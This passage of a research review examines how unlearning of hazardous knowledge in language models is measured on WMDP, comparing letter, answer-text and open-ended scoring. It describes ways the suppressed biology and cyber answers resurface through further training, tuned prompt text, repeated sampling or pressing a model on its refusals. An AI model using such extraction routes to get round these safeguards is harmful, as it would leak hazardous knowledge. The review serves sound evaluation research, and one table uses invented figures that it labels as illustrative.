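Researchers then score the model on WMDP, usually by the answer letter it chooses, and on MMLU to check its general knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the assumption that accuracy close to 25% indicates success. The practice has changed little since. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still evaluates WMDP unlearning by accuracy on the two benchmarks.

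But 25% is probably the wrong target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 WMDP cyber questions, in which human raters judged 20 to be harmless, such as one about which command compresses files. The tested model started at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed at the rest, it would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

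A model without hazardous knowledge would score 37% if it answered every harmless question correctly. On biology, where the answer options contain cues, even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 40%. A model that scores 25% after unlearning may therefore have lost more than hazardous facts.

### Three ways to fall to chance

To answer a lettered question correctly, a model has to retain the fact, match it to its letter (symbol binding) and favour letters over other tokens as a reply. Damage to any of these three abilities can reduce the score to chance. Damage to the third is easy to miss because letter scoring ignores every token except the answer letters.

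*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark study of twelve unlearning methods, examined how unlearning changes the values that Llama 3 8B Instruct gives the four answer letters. NPO lowered all four to similar values, far below those of some meaningless tokens. RMU left the overall pattern closer to the original but changed how the letters ranked. The two unlearned versions could therefore pick the same wrong letter for different reasons.

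Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew up to 128 answers to each WMDP biology question and measured how often at least one was right. For the NPO model, the figure stayed at 26% however many answers they drew. A model that guessed afresh each time would be right at least once in $k$ tries on $1 - (3/4)^k$ of the questions, or about 90% after eight tries. The NPO model can't have been guessing this way, so its 26% seems to reflect a fault in how it answers.

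RMU's figure rose with more samples, which Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret as knowledge leaking out. The multiple-choice result is weak evidence for this, since a model that had forgotten everything and spread its probability evenly over the letters would show the same rise. They found a similar rise when the model wrote its own answers without seeing any options and another model judged them. This is better evidence because guesses are rarely correct in that format.

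Checking an unlearned model's outputs can reveal some hidden knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* describes training a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's output numbers, then testing it on other questions. This test would expose a model that always gave the right letter an unusually low probability, but it could still miss knowledge that appears only when the model writes out an answer.

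### Did the knowledge come back?

Unlearned models often regain high scores after a little more training. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case in which a model's WMDP biology accuracy was 64.4% before unlearning, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after further training. One natural interpretation is that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge.

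Feng and colleagues gave unlearned models further training and scored them in two ways. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when the models were scored on the answer letter. It did not when they were scored on the answer text, with the options hidden and a correction for length, especially for the NPO models. Letter scoring therefore suggests that further training restored the knowledge, while text scoring suggests that it mostly did not.

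These results don't settle whether the facts were removed. The extra training may have restored the model's ability to answer by letter, which would mean that it still had the facts, or it may have taught the model to exploit patterns in the test. To check for the second possibility, Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about fictional writers. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions, which they describe as being about different people. Phi-1.5 was released before these writers were invented, so it had no earlier knowledge of them to recover. The low answer-text scores are also weak evidence that the facts are gone, because this method misses much of what intact models know about biology.

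In another test, they added text to the prompt that an automated search had tuned to draw out the missing answers. Accuracy was then 53.9% by letter and 26.3% by what they call open-ended generation. The second number is hard to interpret because their figure labels that test "maximum text", which is close to their name for answer-text scoring. If the software chose among four option texts, 26.3% is about chance. But if the model wrote its answers without options, it is far above chance and would mean that a lot of knowledge remained.

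The 53.9% may also overstate how much knowledge the model had kept. Feng and colleagues tuned similar text on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorised the test, then added the text to the ordinary model's prompts. The ordinary model's letter score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the model itself hadn't changed. They conclude that the added text can give the model answers, but it might instead have helped a small model use the letters.

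In their last comparison, the researchers used three answer formats on the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. For each question, they searched for added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. The table compares unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, with the original.

| What the model has to do | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
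| Rank the right letter above the other three | Slightly fewer successes | Slightly fewer successes |
| Rank the right letter above every other token | Far fewer successes | Far fewer successes |
| Write out the right answer | Fewer successes | More successes |

The two methods' effects look similar in the first format but are opposite in the third. Someone who tested only written answers would conclude that NPO had made things worse.

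A second measure from the same written-answer task weakens that conclusion. Feng and colleagues also divided the answer's length by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it, so a higher ratio means easier extraction. On biology, the median was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU. By this measure, NPO made the answers harder to extract, but less so than RMU did. RMU does better than NPO on both measures of written answers.

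### Adding "I don't know" to the list

A model that has lost a fact might choose an "I don't know" option if the question includes one. Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. They take the NPO result as a sign of over-forgetting, in which the model avoids the four real options.

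A later control experiment suggests that the models were favouring the last place in the list rather than admitting ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about liking the weather in California. Models trained with NPO and related methods still chose it at a high rate. When the position of this option varied at random, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

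This doesn't fully explain the 94.2%, because the two studies scored the choice differently. Gu and colleagues had the models answer with a letter, while Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts. NPO lowers the probability of text that resembles the forget set, so almost any everyday sentence might be more probable than four biology answers. Scoring an irrelevant sentence by the probability of its text would test this.

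The RMU results differ even more. Gu and colleagues' RMU model chose "I don't know" on 8.8% of questions, compared with 62.5% in the other study. The models and prompts may not have been identical, but the switch from text to letters is an obvious possible explanation. When Gu and colleagues removed the answer options, the RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty only 1.4% of the time, slightly less often than the original model.

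### Twelve methods by letter and in writing

In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues score written answers as well as letter choices. A second model judges whether each reply implies the reference answer. Before unlearning, 70% of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to WMDP biology questions passed.

The NPO and RMU models scored almost the same on WMDP when they answered by letter, at 28% and 27%. When they answered in writing, 2% of the NPO model's replies passed, compared with 16% of the RMU model's. Two other judges gave similar results, so the gap doesn't depend on one grader. But the written test may not have been strictly open-ended, because the prompt seems to have included the answer options. In the study's printed example, the original model's reply begins with "B." and repeats the wording of option B.

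NPO's 2% doesn't show selective forgetting, because a model that can't write a sensible sentence will reveal no biology. In the same example, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string. It also did much worse than RMU on written tests of following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues say that the two methods preserve multiple-choice ability about equally well, although their MMLU figures are 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU.

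Methods that train a model to refuse hazardous questions fail in the opposite way. With one such method, IDK+AP, only 7% of replies revealed the answer, yet Gu and colleagues found that accuracy on lettered questions stayed high, so the model had learned to withhold the answer in only one format. Refusals can also be fragile. When Gu and colleagues added refusal training to an RMU model, it refused 63% of questions at first, but the share fell to 26% when they counted only refusals it maintained after being asked whether it was sure.

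### Do the texts teach the answers?

A low score is also hard to interpret if the forget set doesn't contain the facts in the test. WMDP includes texts for unlearning as well as questions. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), the biology texts come from research papers in PubMed and the cyber texts from passages on GitHub.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched these texts for words of seven or more characters from the correct answers. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. Many of the cyber matches were accidental. For example, a question about where to place a protective value relative to a return address matched a passage about network hardware because the correct answer and the passage both contained the word "address". Of five matches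 they inspected, one reflected shared knowledge.

From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the texts teach the answers to roughly 10 to 15% of the cyber questions. Five cases are too few to support such a narrow range. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, which would put the share of all cyber questions between almost none and a third. The search could also miss answers made of short words or numbers. Hu and colleagues didn't inspect the biology matches in the same way, so the 92.9% probably includes accidental matches too. The difference between the subjects is still large enough to matter.

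The format affects what a fall in the cyber score means. Hu and colleagues' method targets the specific content of the forget set, and it lowered cyber accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. That small drop could be due to a lack of overlap between the forget set and the test questions as much as to weak forgetting. RMU produces much larger drops, which they attribute to a wider disruption of the model's abilities in the subject. Many cyber questions ask what a piece of code does, so a drop that a developer might welcome as a safeguard may mean that the model has become worse at reading code in general.

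### A table across formats

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats side by side, in what they call a cross-format leakage matrix, because they argue that a model hasn't unlearned something if it can still produce it in another format. The table below illustrates such results with invented percentages for the hazardous questions. The last column is needed to tell forgetting from general damage.

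| Model | Letters | Answer text | Open-ended | Harmless questions in the same formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65 | 45 | 40 | Normal |
| Facts removed | 30 | 26 | 2 | Unchanged |
| Use of letters lost | 26 | 44 | 38 | Worse by letter |
| Refuses in writing | 63 | 43 | 3 | Unchanged |
| General damage | 25 | 25 | 0 | Worse in every format |

Only the "facts removed" row supports a claim that the knowledge was really removed. In that row, accuracy falls to about the level of a model that never knew the facts, while harmless knowledge survives, and both hold in every format. That level is near zero for open-ended questions but may be well above 25% for letters, because the test contains cues and harmless questions. If unlearning damages the model's ability to answer by letter only on hazardous topics, the damage won't appear on harmless questions and has to be detected from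 the answer-text and open-ended columns.

By this standard, Fan and colleagues' NPO model looks most like the "general damage" row. Their RMU model is closer to real removal, but 16% of its written replies still gave the answer, and the study didn't establish how often a model that had never learned the material would give it.

Even the right pattern of results can't rule out knowledge that would appear in an untested format or after further training. Tests that retrain a model need a control for what the retraining itself teaches. Hu and colleagues included such a control in a test using facts about invented authors. They trained several unlearned models, and a model that had never seen the facts, on the same small set of examples, then measured the average probability of the right answers. It rose by 0.05 in the control, 0.15 with their own method, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. Only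 the rise beyond 0.05 points to leftover knowledge. For WMDP, the matching control is a model trained without the hazardous texts, and few developers will train a second model from scratch for this.
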